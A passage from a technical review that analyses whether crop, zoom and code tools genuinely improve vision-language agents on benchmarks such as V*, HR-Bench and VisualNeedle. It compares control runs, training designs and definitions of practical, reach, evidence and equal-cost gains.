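| Qwen3.5-Plus | 4.0 | 15.0 | 6.7 | 22.1 |
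| Kimi K2.5 | 6.7 | 10.8 | 10.0 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.7 | 11.4 |

For comparison, a majority vote of three people, who could zoom freely for up to five minutes, got 63% right.

Every model scores higher with real crops than with black ones. The difference is 44 points for Gemini 3.1 Pro, or about 132 questions. Lenient grading can't explain a difference that large, because human reviewers who checked 1,800 answers found the automatic grading only about 3 points too generous.

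However, black crops are a slightly unfair baseline, because eight of the nine models do worse with them than with no tools. The choice of baseline hardly matters for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which gains 44 points over black crops and 40 over no tools. Qwen3.5-Plus gains 15 points over black crops but only 7 over no tools, so more than half of its apparent benefit comes from removing the broken tool.

Chen and colleagues tried other replacements on two of the models:

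| Returned image | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Real crop | 31.2 | 56.0 |
| Random crop | 23.7 | 25.7 |
| Mosaic of the real crop | 12.7 | 17.3 |
| Blurred real crop | 11.3 | 14.0 |
| Random crop that avoids the target | 10.3 | 13.3 |
| Black image | 8.3 | 12.0 |
| No tools | 14.3 | 16.3 |

Blurring the crop removes all of the benefit, so the models need the fine detail and not just a hint about which region matters. The most useful comparison is between the two kinds of random crop, which both return regions the model didn't request and differ mainly in whether the target can appear by chance. Allowing it to appear adds about 40 correct answers for GPT-5.4 and 37 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

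Random crops are therefore sometimes relevant. GPT-5.4 keeps more than half of its tool gain with them, perhaps because it requests so many crops that some inevitably include the target. Gemini 3.1 Pro keeps about a quarter, so most of its gain depends on cropping the right region. In the tests of the six open models, the random crops may also have sometimes included the target, which would make those models look less dependent on their crops than they are.

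On V*, the same nine models depend much less on the returned crops, scoring between 76% and 87% with black crops and between 92% and 97% with real ones. Chen and colleagues take this to mean that older benchmarks depend little on the returned images. That is true of most of the score, but not of the hardest questions. Replacing black crops with real ones reduces Gemini 3.1 Pro's errors from 30 to 5.

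### Keeping only the call or only the result

Guo and colleagues took finished runs of Thyme and DeepEyesV2 and edited them. In one version they kept the text of the call and replaced the result with an empty placeholder. In the other they deleted the call and kept the result. The model then gave a final answer from the edited run. These are the scores for DeepEyesV2 on six of the fifteen benchmarks:

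| Benchmark | Full run | Call only | Result only | Tools forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 82.2 | 83.8 | 81.7 | 80.6 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 72.3 | 70.9 | 68.8 | 71.1 |
| TreeBench | 41.5 | 39.0 | 34.1 | 33.1 |
| ChartQA | 88.1 | 87.1 | 80.2 | 83.3 |
| MathVerse | 52.2 | 48.0 | 40.2 | 48.6 |
| WeMath | 37.8 | 36.2 | 29.9 | 43.1 |

On ChartQA, deleting the tool results lowers the score by only 1.0 point, while forbidding tools lowers it by 4.8. Most of the drop from forbidding tools therefore doesn't come from losing what the tool returned. On MathVerse, deleting the results lowers the score by 4.2 points, or about 166 answers. This is more than the drop from forbidding tools, so the code's output seems to matter there.

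Agents often do worse when given a tool's result without the call than when given neither, as on ChartQA, MathVerse and WeMath. This may be because a number means little without the code that produced it.

Guo and colleagues also measured how often each version matched the full run on whether the model answered a question correctly. For DeepEyesV2 on photographs, the call-only version matched on 90.0% of questions, the result-only version on 82.8%, and the run without tools on 82.9%. They conclude that the format of the call accounts for much of this agent's behaviour. For Thyme, the result-only version matched the full run slightly more often than the call-only version did, but by only 0.2 points on photographs, and most of Thyme's runs contain no call to edit.

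Two problems weaken these comparisons. First, an edited run shares most of its text with the original, while a run without tools starts from scratch with a different prompt, so the edited run would probably agree with the original more often even if neither the call nor the result mattered. Second, the text of an edited run can leak information about earlier results. If a run has several calls, the agent wrote the later ones after seeing the earlier results and may have described them. Wang and colleagues considered replaying finished runs this way but decided against it because of this leakage.

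The scores are also noisy. Thyme made no calls on LogicVista, but it scored 48.3% in the full run, 50.6% in the call-only version and 47.2% in the result-only version. Differences of one or two points elsewhere in this experiment are therefore hard to interpret.

### What a judge thought the calls contributed

In a separate analysis, Guo and colleagues used a language model, Qwen3-VL-30B, to check each run that contained a call for whether the tool's output was new, whether it was correct, and whether the agent used it properly. They counted a run as a genuine contribution if it passed all three checks.

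For DeepEyesV2, the most common verdict on text reading (64%) and charts (57%) was that the tool had only confirmed what the agent already believed. On photographs, 64% of runs were failed or non-contributory. Mathematics and logic had the highest share of genuine contributions, at 40%.

Even among the runs judged to show a genuine contribution, many were on questions that the same agent also solved with tools forbidden (59.7% for DeepEyesV2 and 79.4% for Thyme). These percentages count whole runs, which may contain more than one call.

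These percentages need to be compared with a baseline. DeepEyesV2 solved about 62% of all the questions in this analysis without tools. If the judge had picked the same number of runs from each benchmark at random, about 57% would have been on questions the agent could solve without tools. So the agent needed tools about as often on the runs judged informative as on the others. Either the agent doesn't make its useful calls on the questions where it needs help, or the judge can't identify useful calls.

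Some evidence casts doubt on the judge's labels. The judge classed all 31 of the V* runs in which Thyme called a tool as genuine contributions, yet 9 of them ended in a wrong answer, including 4 on questions that Thyme got right without tools. Human reviewers who checked 40% of the labels broadly agreed with them, but mostly at the level of overall trends. However, an agent that can answer a question without tools may still have used the crop in the run where it called one.

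### A line of text in place of every image

If the returned image often makes no difference, something else must explain why training on tool use raises scores. Shao and colleagues propose that it is the text of the call. Before any image comes back, the model has written which tool to use, where to crop and what to look for. In the kayak example, writing "crop the far left of the bay to check the colour of the kayak" might direct the model's attention to the right part of the first view, making the crop redundant.

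Their main experiment replaces the images during training as well as testing. It compares two copies of Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on the same 65,000 examples. One copy, the agent described earlier, received real images, while the other always received a fixed line of text saying that the tool had skipped the image output.

| Benchmark | Untrained, direct answer | Trained with real images | Trained with the text line |
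|---|---|---|---|
| V* | 80.6 | 78.5 | 78.0 |
| HR-Bench 4K | 71.3 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| HR-Bench 8K | 68.6 | 64.4 | 67.5 |
| MMStar (general visual reasoning) | 62.8 | 61.3 | 62.7 |
| CV-Bench 2D (spatial reasoning) | 75.5 | 73.4 | 72.3 |
| CV-Bench 3D (spatial reasoning) | 84.8 | 72.2 | 73.7 |
| Average | 73.9 | 69.8 | 71.2 |

The copy that never received a crop scored 1.39 points higher on average and was faster, taking 2.9 seconds per V* question against 4.1. Each copy was trained only once, so a score difference this small may be chance, but the experiment does show that this model did not need returned images on these tests.

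This result is weaker evidence that the gain comes from the text of the calls, because neither copy does better than the untrained model's average score for direct answers.

Another control supports the same conclusion. The copy described earlier, whose training calls had no reasoning and no working code, did slightly better on V* and HR-Bench 4K than a copy trained on the full text of the calls. The text helped only on the 2D spatial test, where the copy trained with it scored 70.9% and the copy trained without it scored 63.2%.

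The coordinates don't seem to matter either. Shao and colleagues trained models on examples with correct crop coordinates and on the same examples with the coordinates shuffled between questions. Over three training runs on Qwen3-VL-8B, the models averaged 78.3% with correct coordinates and 78.6% with shuffled ones. Shao and colleagues suggest that having to name a region is a useful routine even if the coordinates are wrong. This differs from their original claim that the text helps because it gives the location to look at. The models answered directly in the test, so the result may not apply to an agent that makes real calls.

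The best direct evidence for the hypothesis comes from an audit of 1,000 training examples. Gemini 3 Flash answered 51.2% of the questions when given only the question, 73.5% with the original image added, and 73.1% with the text of the first call in place of the image. The text therefore contains a lot of visual information. However, the models that wrote these examples had access to the image, and their reasoning may describe what was in it. The final answer rarely appeared in the code, but any such description would be in the reasoning. The audit also compares the text with the original image, not with the returned crop.

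### Models that expect real images

Mini-o3's 64-point fall appears to contradict the idea that returned images are redundant, but Shao and colleagues argue that results of this kind mix up two causes. The model was trained to use an image of the region it requested, and in the test it receives a kind of input that was absent from its training. Its score may fall because it lacks the image or because it hasn't learned how to respond to the unfamiliar input.

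Mini-o3's results largely support this objection. Even with forced answers, its score falls far below its score without tools, and when crops are measured one at a time, the real ones help only modestly on average. Some of the large models have the same problem. On HR-Bench, Qwen3.5-Plus scores 90.5% with real crops and 38.5% with black ones, which is below the 47.5% it gets from the question alone. Kimi K2.5 and Qwen3-VL-235B also do worse with the full photograph and black crops than with no picture. The black crops took no information away from the photograph, so the models must have stopped using it properly or failed to finish.

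The objection is weaker for VisualNeedle. Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 40 points higher there with tools than without, and neither score involves false images. If the text of the calls produced this gain, much of it should remain with black crops, because the model still writes its own calls, but none of it remains. The mismatch could explain some of this fall, but it can't easily explain why random crops help only when they are allowed to contain the target, since both kinds of random crop are equally unexpected.

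Qwen3-VL-8B is a counterexample on V* itself. Both branches of the Visual Evidence Gain measurement use the same call text, so the text can't explain the difference between them.

The two positions conflict less than they appear to. Shao and colleagues limit their claim to current training data and their benchmarks, where the initial view of the image often contains enough detail. Their experiment also tests something different. Replacing images at test time shows whether a particular model relies on them, whereas replacing them in training shows whether a model could learn to do as well without them. A model may therefore rely heavily on its crops even though one trained differently would not need any.

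A fair test of the text hypothesis needs a case in which real crops clearly help. VisualNeedle is probably too hard for small models to provide one. DeepEyes scores 9.0% without tools and 7.7% with them, and ACTIVE-o3, another model trained to choose where to zoom, scores 6.0% and 8.3%. Mini-o3 on VisualProbe is a better candidate because it scores 21 points higher with tools than without. Researchers could repeat its training with a line of text in place of every crop, then compare the two versions under the same limits. If the version without crops kept most of the gain, the hypothesis would have passed a much harder test than V*.

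## Separating the effect of training from the effect of tools

Developers of tool-using models usually compare the original model without tools to the trained model with tools. Xiang and colleagues, for example, trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples of tool use. On their benchmark, the original model scored 33.3% without tools, and the trained model scored 45.8% with them. The 12.5-point gain can't be credited to tools alone, because the training may also have taught the model to read charts and photographs better, which would help even without tools.

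### Four scores instead of two

Separating the effects of training and tools requires testing a model before and after training, with and without tools each time. Ma and colleagues ran all four combinations for both models in their crop-and-zoom study. They averaged the scores over the same six benchmarks as in their blocked-tool experiment.

| Model | Training | Without tools | With tools | Tool gap |
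|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Before | 48.4 | 41.9 | −6.4 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | After | 63.4 | 65.4 | +2.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | Before | 53.0 | 61.2 | +8.2 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | After | 69.3 | 74.2 | +4.9 |

The usual comparison gives a gain of 17.0 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 21.2 for Qwen3-VL. One way to split it is

total gain = change in the score without tools + tool gap after training

Training accounts for 15.0 of the gain for Qwen2.5-VL and tools for 2.0. For Qwen3-VL, the split is 16.3 and 4.9. Most of the gain for both models would therefore remain with the tools off.

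The split depends on the order of the steps, though. If Qwen2.5-VL gets its tools first and its training second, the tools cost 6.4 points and the training adds 23.4. The two answers differ because training changed how much the tools were worth. A three-part split shows that change separately:

total gain = change in the score without tools + tool gap before training + change in the tool gap

This gives 15.0 − 6.4 + 8.4 for Qwen2.5-VL and 16.3 + 8.2 − 3.3 for Qwen3-VL. Training changed the crop tool's effect on Qwen2.5-VL from harmful (−6.4) to slightly helpful (+2.0). It reduced the tool's benefit to Qwen3-VL, whose developers had already trained it to crop, from 8.2 to 4.9.

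A growing tool gap is not always a good sign, because training may have made the model worse at answering without tools, as may have happened with Mini-o3.

### What the tool contribution ratio measures

Ma and colleagues trained each model on about 15,000 questions by reinforcement learning, rewarding only correct final answers. They tested 21 checkpoints (copies of the model saved at regular intervals), including the starting model. Their summary measure, the tool contribution ratio, was 0.30 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.22 for Qwen3-VL.

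To calculate it, they take two changes since the start of training at every checkpoint: the change in the score without tools and the change in the tool gap. They drop the minus signs and add up each kind of change over the whole run. Then

ratio = total change in tool gap / (total change in tool gap + total change in score without tools)

The ratio ignores signs, so it is not a share of the final improvement. Qwen3-VL's ratio of 0.22 does not mean that tools supplied 22% of its gain. Its score rose by 13.0 points with tools and by 16.3 points without them, so its tool gap shrank.

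The ratio also leaves out any tool benefit present at the first checkpoint, so a model with a steady 20-point tool gap throughout training would have a ratio of zero. Early changes count for more than late ones because they are present at more checkpoints. The calculation also rescales each benchmark by its largest change, which gives benchmarks with small changes as much weight as those with large ones. The 95% intervals are wide and overlap, at 0.20 to 0.41 for Qwen2.5-VL and 0.10 to 0.31 for Qwen3-VL, so the two models may not really differ.

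A simpler experiment in the same paper is more persuasive. The researchers repeated the training without tool access, then tested the models without tools. Qwen2.5-VL scored 64.4%, against 63.6% for the version trained with the tool. Qwen3-VL scored 67.8%, against 68.1% for the version trained with the tool, though the paper also gives that second score as 69.3%. The improvement in direct answering therefore seems to come from practice on the questions, with or without cropping.

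In these runs, Qwen2.5-VL scored about 1 point higher with tools at every stage than with no tools at any stage, and Qwen3-VL scored about 6 points higher. Qwen3-VL's advantage probably predates this training, because the model had a tool gap of 8.2 points before it began.

### Fewer bad calls, but few new corrections

Before training, Qwen2.5-VL got 39.8% of questions wrong when it called the tool on questions it could answer without it. After training, it got 4.4% wrong. The share of failures that its calls corrected rose only from 9.7% to 13.2%. Qwen3-VL's error rate when it called the tool on questions it could answer without it also fell, from 15.7% to 6.8%, but the share of failures that its calls corrected fell from 41.1% to 36.6%.

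Correction rates are hard to compare before and after training because the failures that remain are harder than the original ones. The correction rate rose substantially on the failures from before training but barely changed on the questions the models still couldn't answer without tools. Ma and colleagues conclude that the models learned to coexist safely with the tool rather than master it.

They also examined the questions from V*, HR-Bench 4K and the hard VisualProbe set that Qwen2.5-VL failed without tools both before and after training. The trained model still failed 370 of these questions with the tool available, and in 271 of those cases it never called the tool. Two of the researchers labelled a random sample of 100 of the 271, along with all 99 failures that did include a call.

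| What happened | Number labelled |
|---|---|
| No call, though the model should have made one | 82 of 100 |
| No call, and not clearly a mistake | 18 of 100 |
| Call with the wrong crop | 52 of 99 |
| Call with the right crop, but a wrong answer | 37 of 99 |
| Call with the right crop, but the target was still hard to see | 10 of 99 |

If the sample is representative, about 220 of the 370 failures were missed opportunities to call a tool. Calling one in all 220 cases might have fixed only about 30 of them, if the trained model's overall correction rate of 13.2% applied.

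### The Pure-Text Reasoner

The same question applies to DeepEyesV2, because it is also a trained version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B. For comparison, Guo and colleagues trained a tool-free model, the Pure-Text Reasoner, from the same starting model on largely the same data. This is the text-only model they used earlier as a second reference for solved sets.

A larger model, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, rewrote 53,000 visual examples from DeepEyesV2's training set as reasoning in text with no tool calls. The new model was trained on these rewritten examples, then with reinforcement learning on 30,000 questions, with a reward for correct answers.

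The Pure-Text Reasoner scores higher than DeepEyesV2 with tools on 12 of the 15 benchmarks, and its average over all 15 is 1.3 points higher. Most of that lead comes from WeMath (46.3% against 37.8%) and OCRBench (88.8% against 81.4%). DeepEyesV2's developers report a higher OCRBench score for it, which would almost close the gap on that benchmark. On V*, the two differ by only two questions. DeepEyesV2 is clearly ahead only on ChartQA (88.1% against 83.4%).

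The comparison is good evidence that a 7-billion-parameter model can reach this level without tools, but weaker evidence that tool training adds nothing, because the two models' training also differed in other ways. DeepEyesV2 learned from examples written by Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. Its reinforcement learning set had 82,000 questions, and Guo and colleagues kept only those that their model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong. A model learns nothing in this kind of training from questions it always gets right or always gets wrong, so the filter may have made training more efficient. The rewritten examples may also contain facts that the original models found with tools. Guo and colleagues describe the Pure-Text Reasoner as a diagnostic reference, not a strict control.

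### When training on tools makes a model worse

Tool training can lower scores as well as raise them. When Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to use tools, its score on V*'s 76 spatial-relation questions fell from 71.05% to 57.89%, a loss of 10 correct answers. The overall V* score fell by only about 2 points, so this drop is easy to miss in the total.

In *ToolVision*, Mao, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking to imitate the tool use of a much stronger model, and the smaller model's V* score dropped from 77.5% to 59.7%. The stronger model could judge crop coordinates by eye, but the smaller one could not, so its crops often missed the target. When the researchers instead chose examples whose tool results also helped small models, and included an object detector to find the target, the score after imitation training was 77.0%.

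Narrow training can damage unrelated skills. Xiang and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3.5-9B only on visual search. With tools, its visual search score rose from 38.7% to 57.3%, but its score for rebuilding web pages fell from 42.0% to 21.6%. They suggest that a habit of cropping small regions interferes with a task that requires looking at the whole page.

A low score with tools could mean that the model has lost an ability or that it is using tools badly, and only testing it without tools can show which. Hu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *PRIOR*, ran this test at two stages of training. They first trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B to imitate 2,000 worked examples, three quarters of which used tools, then applied reinforcement learning. They trained three versions of the model on examples with different numbers of tool calls. The scores cover 6,431 questions from V*, ChartQA, MathVista, WeMath and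 CharXiv.

| Calls per tool-using example | Stage | With tools | Without tools | Tool gap | Questions with a call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Imitation | 59.3 | 59.7 | −0.3 | 68% |
| 1 | Reinforcement | 67.7 | 67.7 | 0.0 | 75% |
| 2 or 3 | Imitation | 47.4 | 62.1 | −14.7 | 59% |
| 2 or 3 | Reinforcement | 67.7 | 70.6 | −2.9 | 21% |
| 4 or more | Imitation | 43.5 | 63.5 | −20.1 | 51% |
| 4 or more | Reinforcement | 66.2 | 68.9 | −2.7 | 5% |

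After imitation training, the version with the longest examples could still answer without tools, scoring 63.5% with them off. Reinforcement learning then raised its score with tools on by 22.8 points, mostly because the model almost stopped calling them, not because it used them better. The loss from having tools on shrank by 17.4 points, and better direct answers added the other 5.4.

Hu and colleagues explain the retreat with a simplified model of reinforcement learning on one question. If I is the share of attempts that call a tool, C the accuracy of those attempts and D the accuracy of the rest, then

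rate of change of I = I × (1 − I) × (C − D)

During training, a model learns to call a tool more often only while calls succeed more often than direct answers. If calls succeed 40% of the time and direct answers 60%, the model calls the tool less and less, even if its success rate with calls is rising. The model can therefore stop using a tool that would have become useful with more practice.

### Rewards based on paired runs

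An obvious remedy is to pay the model a bonus for using tools. When Ma and colleagues added a small bonus for correct answers that included a call, Qwen2.5-VL fixed more failures but also broke more successes. Mao and colleagues instead tie the bonus to whether tools seem to help on a particular question, using runs made before reinforcement learning starts:

1. The model tries the question 16 times without tools. If it is right at most 8 times, the question is a candidate.
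2. The model tries each candidate 8 more times with tools available but optional.
3. If at least two correct attempts used a tool and at most one did not, a successful tool run on that question earns a bonus of 0.5. If exactly one correct attempt used a tool, the bonus is 0.2.
4. Questions that the model got right 9 to 15 times without tools stay in the training set with no bonus.

The resulting model scored 85.9% on V*. A version trained with the same 0.2 bonus on every question scored 77.0% and did worse on the other eight benchmarks. With no bonus, tool calls fell to zero during training, as the formula from Hu and colleagues would predict for an unreliable tool.

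The labels measure the need for tools only roughly, because the procedure never subtracts the success rate without tools from the success rate with them. Suppose the model gets a question right half the time whether or not it uses a tool, and it calls a tool on every attempt in step 2. The question can easily earn the full bonus even though the tool makes no difference. The method works better than a uniform bonus, but that doesn't show that the selected questions needed tools. The model's 8.4-point gain on V* over its starting point also combines the effects of training and tools.

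### Tool skill that an untrained model lacks

A model that has never learned where to crop may get nothing from a tool that could help it a lot, so the results so far don't necessarily mean that tools matter little. The best evidence for this comes from Xiang and colleagues, who kept a training example only if its answer was correct and its tool results made an untrained Qwen3.5-9B more likely to answer correctly.

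| Model | Untrained, no tools | Untrained, tools | Trained, tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 30.8 | 33.9 | 41.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 24.0 | 23.3 | 32.9 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 33.3 | 32.1 | 45.8 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 38.8 | 43.8 | 49.3 |

Judging by the untrained Qwen3.5-9B, the tools are slightly harmful. After training, the same model with the same tools scores 13.7 points higher.

The table doesn't include the trained models without tools. Xiang and colleagues did test three of the trained models without tools, on the four full chart and table tests from which they had drawn part of their benchmark. All three beat their untrained versions on all four tests, by 1.1 to 16.0 points, so some of the gain from training doesn't depend on having tools. However, when they trained Qwen3.5-9B on the same questions using examples without tool calls, it scored lower than every version trained on examples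 with tool calls, and more than 3.4 points below the best.

Another of their experiments held the answering model fixed. They recorded the trained model's tool calls and results, removed its reasoning and final answers, and gave the rest to the original, untrained Qwen3.5-9B. Its score rose from 33.3% to 44.5%, close to the trained model's 45.8%. The untrained model's visual perception hadn't changed, so the gain must come from the evidence that the trained model's calls collected, which the untrained model could use but couldn't gather itself. On some tasks the calls may give away part of the answer, for instance when they contain draft code for the web page the model has to rebuild. But scores also rose on two outside benchmarks, by 5.0 and 8.0 points.

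The choice of training examples can also change how well a model uses tools without much change in how well it answers directly. From their examples with four or more calls, Hu and colleagues kept those with the most reasoning before each call. After reinforcement learning, the model trained on this subset scored 68.6% without tools, close to the earlier model's 68.9%. Its tool gap was +1.2 points, compared with −2.7 for the earlier model, and was positive on all five benchmarks.

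Tool calls don't account for all of that difference. On ChartQA, the new model gained 25 correct answers with tools available, but it called a tool on only about 15 questions.

### Training a model to do without the tool

A model might also learn from a tool during training and then no longer need it. In the four-cell design, this would count as an improvement without tools, even though the tool helped produce it. *Tool-to-Self* (Cui, Dong and colleagues, 2026) looked for this effect by training copies of one model with and without tools, four times each. In the tool-trained copies, the tool gap peaked at 6.4 points early in training and then fell to 3.6, while the overall score kept rising for a time.

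They then took questions that the starting model could answer only with a tool's help, and counted how many the tool-trained copies later solved without tools while the copies trained without tools still failed. This share peaked at about 19% and ended at 14% when the necessary detail survived the software's preparation of the image for the model, but stayed near 2% when the detail was lost. In the kayak example, a model could learn to notice a small orange shape that is still visible in the shrunken photograph, but no training can restore pixels that the shrinking removed. Sending the images that had lost detail at higher resolution made their questions almost as learnable as the others. The count ignores questions that only the copies trained without tools solved, so part of the 14% may be chance.

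Tool-to-Self tries to increase this transfer. During reinforcement learning, the harness withholds the tool's output more and more often, and the model has to write a prediction of it instead. The tool still runs, and the model earns a reward when its prediction matches the hidden output. By the end of training, the share of transferred questions was 42%, and the model averaged 74.3% without tools, compared with 70.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning from the same checkpoint.

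The largest reported gain, 11.9 points on V*, is measured against a weak baseline. Ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 78.5% to 73.3%, so the gain over the original model is only 6.7 points. Mini-o3, which still uses its crop tool, scores 3.0 points higher than the Tool-to-Self model in the same comparison. Cui and colleagues attribute the smaller gains on fine-detail tests to information missing from the model's first view.

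## Which gains count as genuine

Two researchers can agree on every score in a comparison and still disagree about whether the tools helped, because "a genuine gain" has at least four meanings. Testing for each kind of gain requires different runs.

| Kind of gain | What it means | Question it settles | Runs it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practical | A higher score in the set-up people will use | Should I switch the tools on? | Both protocols, with the real product's prompts, limits and image handling |
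| Reach | Solving questions that the model can't solve without tools in as many attempts | Can the model now do something new? | Many attempts at each question under both protocols |
| Evidence | Right answers that depend on what the tool returned | Does the model use the output? | Observation replacement |
| Equal-cost | A higher score than the same budget buys without tools | Are tools the best use of the money? | A base run that spends as much |

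All four need the same trained model in both runs, because Ma and colleagues found that most of the improvement from training with a crop tool remained when they switched the tool off.

### What each definition misses

Customers care about practical gains, but a practical gain does not show what caused it. A better prompt might have produced the same gain for less money. The gain may also come from a second model. On the video questions of *AgentVidBench* (2026), Qwen3.5-27B scored 29% in a single turn and 36% inside an agent framework called DVD. The framework's video-recognition tool was another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which may have interpreted the videos better than Qwen did.

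Reach gains must exist in principle. Lin and Xu (2025), in *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, give the example of checking every number up to ten million. A program can do this in a few dozen tokens, while a model working in text must write out millions of steps, so more attempts won't help under any realistic token limit. They also tested reach on 512 hard mathematics problems without images, giving Qwen3-8B 256 attempts at each. About 15.4% of the problems were solvable only with Python and 1.8% only without it. However, the Python version had also been trained with reinforcement learning, while the other was the original model, so training may explain part of the difference.

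Counting a question as solvable without tools if any of several attempts succeeds works badly on multiple-choice tests such as V*. A model that guesses among four options has a 99% chance of choosing correctly at least once in 16 attempts, so almost every question would count as solvable. Comparing success rates with and without tools avoids this problem. In *R^2*, Zhao, Wang and Yang (2026; a different group from the developers of PyVision) ran Qwen3-VL-8B several times on each question with and without image tools. They called a question tool-beneficial if the model succeeded much more often with tools and actually used them. Such questions made up at most 12.44% of any of their seven benchmarks, and the model reliably solved more than 60% of V* and HR-Bench with or without tools. The shares changed with Mini-o3, so a question's label depends on the model tested.

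The strict version of reach also does not measure reliability. A tool that raises the success rate on a question from 30% to 90% is very useful, but it adds nothing to the list of questions the model can solve.

Measuring an evidence gain requires a sensible replacement for the tool's output. Wang and colleagues suggest text from another part of the image for a text-reading tool, a shifted box for a tool that locates objects, and a frame from another moment for video. The choice of replacement can affect the result. *Agents that Matter* (2026) illustrates this with systems made up of several language-model agents. Removing an agent lowered the success rate in 91% of the cases tested, while giving its job to a different model usually changed little and helped in 46% of cases. A model can also depend on a tool's output without benefiting from it, because the output can be misleading.

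A gain measured at equal resource use depends on which resource the tester holds equal. DVD gained 7 points but used about 149,000 tokens per question, compared with 14,000 for the single turn. Whether that is too many depends on the value of a right answer. Using more tokens also doesn't guarantee a gain. STAR, another framework in the same comparison, used 40,000 tokens per question and scored 8%.

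### Five hard cases

**The wording of a call helps, but the model ignores the returned image.** Suppose writing the call leads the agent to spot the kayak in its first view, so it gives the same answer whatever the crop contains. This is a practical gain but not an evidence gain. It is a reach gain only if the model can't do as well when a tool-free prompt asks it to write down where to look. It is an equal-cost gain only if the agent also beats a version that makes the same calls but receives a line of text instead of the crop. Shao and colleagues recommend that developers of image agents always report this text-only control. In their experiment, the control was faster than returning real images. A timing run that also skipped executing the calls took 46% less time per question than the run with real images.

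When a model runs code to check a sum it already had right, the check uses tokens without changing the answer, so it produces no practical, reach or equal-cost gain on that question. Observation replacement could still make the check look like an evidence gain, because the model may abandon its correct answer if the harness returns a wrong number, which lowers the score. An empty result is a fairer replacement here because it shows whether the model could have managed without the check. Checking may still be worthwhile if the model gets one such sum in ten wrong, so it makes more sense to judge the habit over many questions than by a single call.

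When a test shrinks images before the model sees them, a zoom tool can restore the lost resolution. The model couldn't recover that detail through repeated attempts without the tool, so the improvement counts as both a reach gain and an evidence gain. It is a practical gain only if the users' software also shrinks images. Otherwise, it is a protocol artefact that would disappear if the test sent the full-resolution image.

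Zooming can still supply the detail with less compute than sending the full photograph. Suppose the kayak photograph measures 4,000 by 3,000 pixels, or 12 million pixels. The shrunken copy has about 1.8 million, and a square crop enlarged to 1,200 pixels a side adds 1.4 million. If compute rises in proportion to the number of pixels, the copy and the crop together take about a quarter as much as the full photograph.

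Large gains on VisualNeedle need similarly careful interpretation, because Chen and colleagues chose details that a shrunken view of the whole image doesn't reliably show. Zooming would add less on ordinary photographs.

**A tool can save time without correcting any answers.** Accuracy alone doesn't show this gain. Detecting it requires checking whether the model reaches the same score with less time or computation, rather than a higher score with the same amount. The saving has to be measured because tools often add work. Guo and colleagues found that DeepEyesV2 wrote an average of 445 tokens per question with tools and 413 without, while Thyme wrote 272 with tools and 259 without. These counts exclude any images the tools returned.

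Zhao and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-8B to prefer correct runs with fewer redundant calls. It made 12% fewer calls than a version trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, and the two had almost the same average accuracy (68.1% and 68.0%). This small reduction is a real improvement for anyone who pays per call.

A gain that appears only above a certain round limit counts as a practical gain only for people whose product allows that many rounds. Testing for a gain at equal budget requires raising the base run's budget along with the limit, because which system performs better can depend on the budget.

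*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) compares Gemini 2.5 Flash working as one agent and as several in sequence, on tasks without images. With a requested thinking budget of 100 tokens, the sequence scored 46.2% and the single agent 33.3%. With 1,000 tokens, the single agent led by 55.1% to 50.7%. The requested budgets were equal, but the actual output was not. At the 100-token setting, the sequence wrote 527 visible words per question and the single agent 138, which may explain part of the sequence's lead.

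### A ladder of control runs

*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends that anyone evaluating one part of an agent state what the part changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. A ladder of runs that adds the parts one at a time can supply most of this information. Here is an invented ladder for one model on 1,000 questions. The blocked and replaced runs are limited to 5 rounds, and the vote uses as many tokens as the 20-round run.

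| Run | Score |
|---|---|
| Base | 62% |
| Base, with a vote over several answers | 64% |
| Tools described but blocked | 57% |
| Tools run, observations replaced | 61% |
| Full tools, limit of 5 rounds | 66% |
| Full tools, limit of 20 rounds | 70% |

Subtracting pairs of scores gives these effects:

- Overall gain: 70 − 62 = +8 points.
- Gain over equal cost: 70 − 64 = +6 points.
- Effect of the instructions: 57 − 62 = −5 points.
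- Effect of letting the calls run: 61 − 57 = +4 points.
- Effect of the real observations: 66 − 61 = +5 points.
- Effect of extra rounds: 70 − 66 = +4 points.

The last four are the steps from the base run to the full agent, and they add up to the overall gain of 8 points (−5 + 4 + 5 + 4). The practical gain is 8 points for a product that allows 20 rounds and 4 points for one that allows 5. The equal-cost gain is 6 points, and the evidence gain is 5 points at the lower limit. The ladder can't show a reach gain because that would require repeated attempts at every question.

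If about 12% of the answers change between two runs, as in the earlier invented example, a 4-point gain on 1,000 questions is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 2-point gain from voting would not be statistically significant.

The −5 probably makes the instructions look worse than they are, because a blocked tool is also an obstacle. A less disruptive test would supply working tools that don't suit the question. *ToolMATH* (2026) includes this control for text-based math problems. On its main set, the intended tools often did little better than unsuitable ones, but their advantage was much larger on a harder set.

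In their text-only ladder, Zhang and colleagues tested the effect of extra rounds by comparing an agent limited to a single turn, which could contain several calls, with one allowed more turns. On the school maths problems, lifting the limit added 4.4 points for Qwen3-4B and 3.7 for GPT-4.1-mini, but nothing for Qwen3-32B.

### Why the order of the steps matters

The hypothetical ladder adds real observations first and extra rounds second. To reverse the order, the tester needs one more run, with replaced observations and a limit of 20 rounds. Suppose the model scores 58% on that run because false crops lead it to keep trying and each new crop misleads it further.

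| | Limit of 5 | Limit of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced observations | 61% | 58% |
| Real observations | 66% | 70% |

In this order, extra rounds lower the score by 3 points and real observations raise it by 12. The total gain, from 61% to 70%, is still 9 points, but it is divided differently between the two changes. Both results are correct, because more rounds help this model only when the crops are real, and real crops help more when the model has more rounds to use them.

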